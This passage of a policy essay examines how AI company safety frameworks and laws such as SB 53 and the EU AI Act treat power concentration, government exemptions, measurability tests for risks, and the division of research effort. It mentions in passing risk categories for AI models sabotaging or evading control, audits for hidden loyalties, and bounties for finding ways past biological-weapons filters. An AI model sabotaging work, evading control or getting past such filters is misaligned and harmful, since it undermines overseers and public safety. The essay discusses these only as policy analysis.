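The trigger is also badly suited to the danger. It applies when models can replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or when AI research doubles the pace of AI progress. A government can watch its opponents with models well below that threshold, like those the consultant in Mali used to build a national surveillance system. Zvi adds that the planned safeguards would help against stolen models, and perhaps against misuse by insiders, but don't address concentration of power.

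AI companies also give governments special trust. In February, Anthropic did not require its biological-weapons filters on a version of Claude for people with American Secret or Top Secret clearance, who number in the millions. Vetting is a sensible protection against terrorists, but it doesn't protect against misuse by the state itself, because a clearance shows only that the state trusts someone. Anthropic does refuse some government uses, and lists its red lines on surveillance and autonomous weapons among its benefits to the public, but these limits last only as long as the company chooses to keep them.

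The laws have a similar gap. SB 53 excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These exemptions exist because California can't regulate the federal government and EU members keep control of their own national security. But a leader who wants to stay in power can often change the law first and then act lawfully. The EU code does mention concentration of power as an example of a further risk that companies might identify, but it doesn't require them to test for it.

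A conflict of interest may explain some of the gap. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees them. This normal corporate arrangement could work well against outside criminals, but it works less well if the leaders themselves misuse the model. Governments write the laws that apply to AI companies and are also their customers.

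### Do the tests screen out speculative risks?

OpenAI's "plausible" test requires a believable chain of causes, which Martin's scenarios of war and dictatorship all have. The test therefore excludes less than its name suggests, though it would exclude a danger that nobody can explain, such as a weapon based on unknown physics.

The requirement that a risk be measurable is much harder to meet. A company can test whether a model finds software flaws or answers questions about viruses, but not whether it would help somebody become dictator. That depends on who controls the model, whether the army obeys and what the courts do, so the same model could be harmless in one country and dangerous in another. A capability threshold is therefore a poor way to detect this danger, even when the evidence for it is good, as it is for AI surveillance.

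The test deliberately excludes some risks, but speculative ones can still pass it. Self-improving AI was speculative in 2025, but OpenAI tracked it because the company could measure progress on research tasks. The framework's Critical level for biology also covers help with new threats. Advanced nuclear arms and nanoweapons would probably fail the test because nobody has agreed which abilities to measure.

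There is good reason to use such tests, because a rule like "if a model can do this, we will add these safeguards" works only if someone can find out whether the model can do it. Without a measurement, a company could always claim that its model was still short of the threshold, and outsiders couldn't show otherwise. Working on a long list of unmeasured dangers might also take staff away from the dangers they can reduce.

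Anthropic's criteria don't require a danger to be measurable, so it could include novel weapons even though it could hardly test for them. OpenAI's test would have made that harder. Including them seems right, given how many people such a weapon could kill. But Anthropic's approach also makes it harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold, and the company relied heavily on a few experts' opinions when it had to judge Mythos 5.

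Some dangers may look unmeasurable only because we lack a good method for measuring them. In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter (2026) points out that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. This could usefully estimate the losses from a particular attack, but it would be much less reliable for estimating how likely the attack is. It would also be hard to apply to a dictatorship, because the worst effects aren't insured losses.

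Companies could also measure parts of the danger from concentrated power. They could test whether a model follows plainly illegal orders from an official, have outsiders audit it for hidden loyalties, or count the employees who can use it without leaving a record. These measures wouldn't give the probability of a coup, but companies already rely on tests of virology knowledge that don't give the probability of an epidemic.

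It makes sense to require measurement before a danger can trigger a binding rule, but much less sense to require it before anyone studies the danger. OpenAI's research categories partly reflect this, though the list is short and, apart from nuclear and radiological weapons, covers only ways a model might act on its own or evade control. Adding a category for the seizure of power would take little effort and would make someone responsible for working out what to measure.

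### Who gets the money and staff

There is little good public evidence on how companies or governments divide research effort between kinds of misuse. The available figures are indirect. One crude measure is the space that Anthropic's February report gave to each category:

| Category | Pages | Rating in February |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | 45 | Very low but not negligible |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | 17 | Very low but not negligible |
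| Novel chemical and biological weapons | 7 | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Automated research | 5 | Very low |

Novel weapons had the highest risk rating but took up about 9% of the pages. Page counts don't measure how many staff work on a risk, and a risk with few safeguards and tests takes less space to describe. Still, the split is consistent with companies doing most of their work on risks they already have methods for.

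Spending on safeguards shows the same priorities. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 to anyone who finds a new general way past its filters. The programme tests only biological questions, and an average of more than 100 people a month have taken part since May 2025. Anthropic also expects that outside researchers do the equivalent of dozens of full-time jobs examining how its models behave, mostly looking for misalignment. It gives no similar figure for research on misuse.

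Constantin reports that new monitoring at OpenAI adds about 20% in computing overhead. That is a serious expense, but the figure doesn't separate monitoring for human misuse from monitoring for misbehaving models. The size of OpenAI's effort is also in dispute. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

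Government institutes seem to concentrate on the same few dangers. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* says risk-assessment teams at the British and American AI institutes treat a major cyber, biological or chemical attack as a credible concern. These dangers also have the most developed tests. AI companies and institutes probably give much less support to research on coups, command systems and surveillance. But defence ministries and universities have studied war and dictatorship for decades, and nobody has counted how much of that work now deals with AI. To identify neglected dangers, a funder would need that count and the number of full-time staff each company assigns to each danger.
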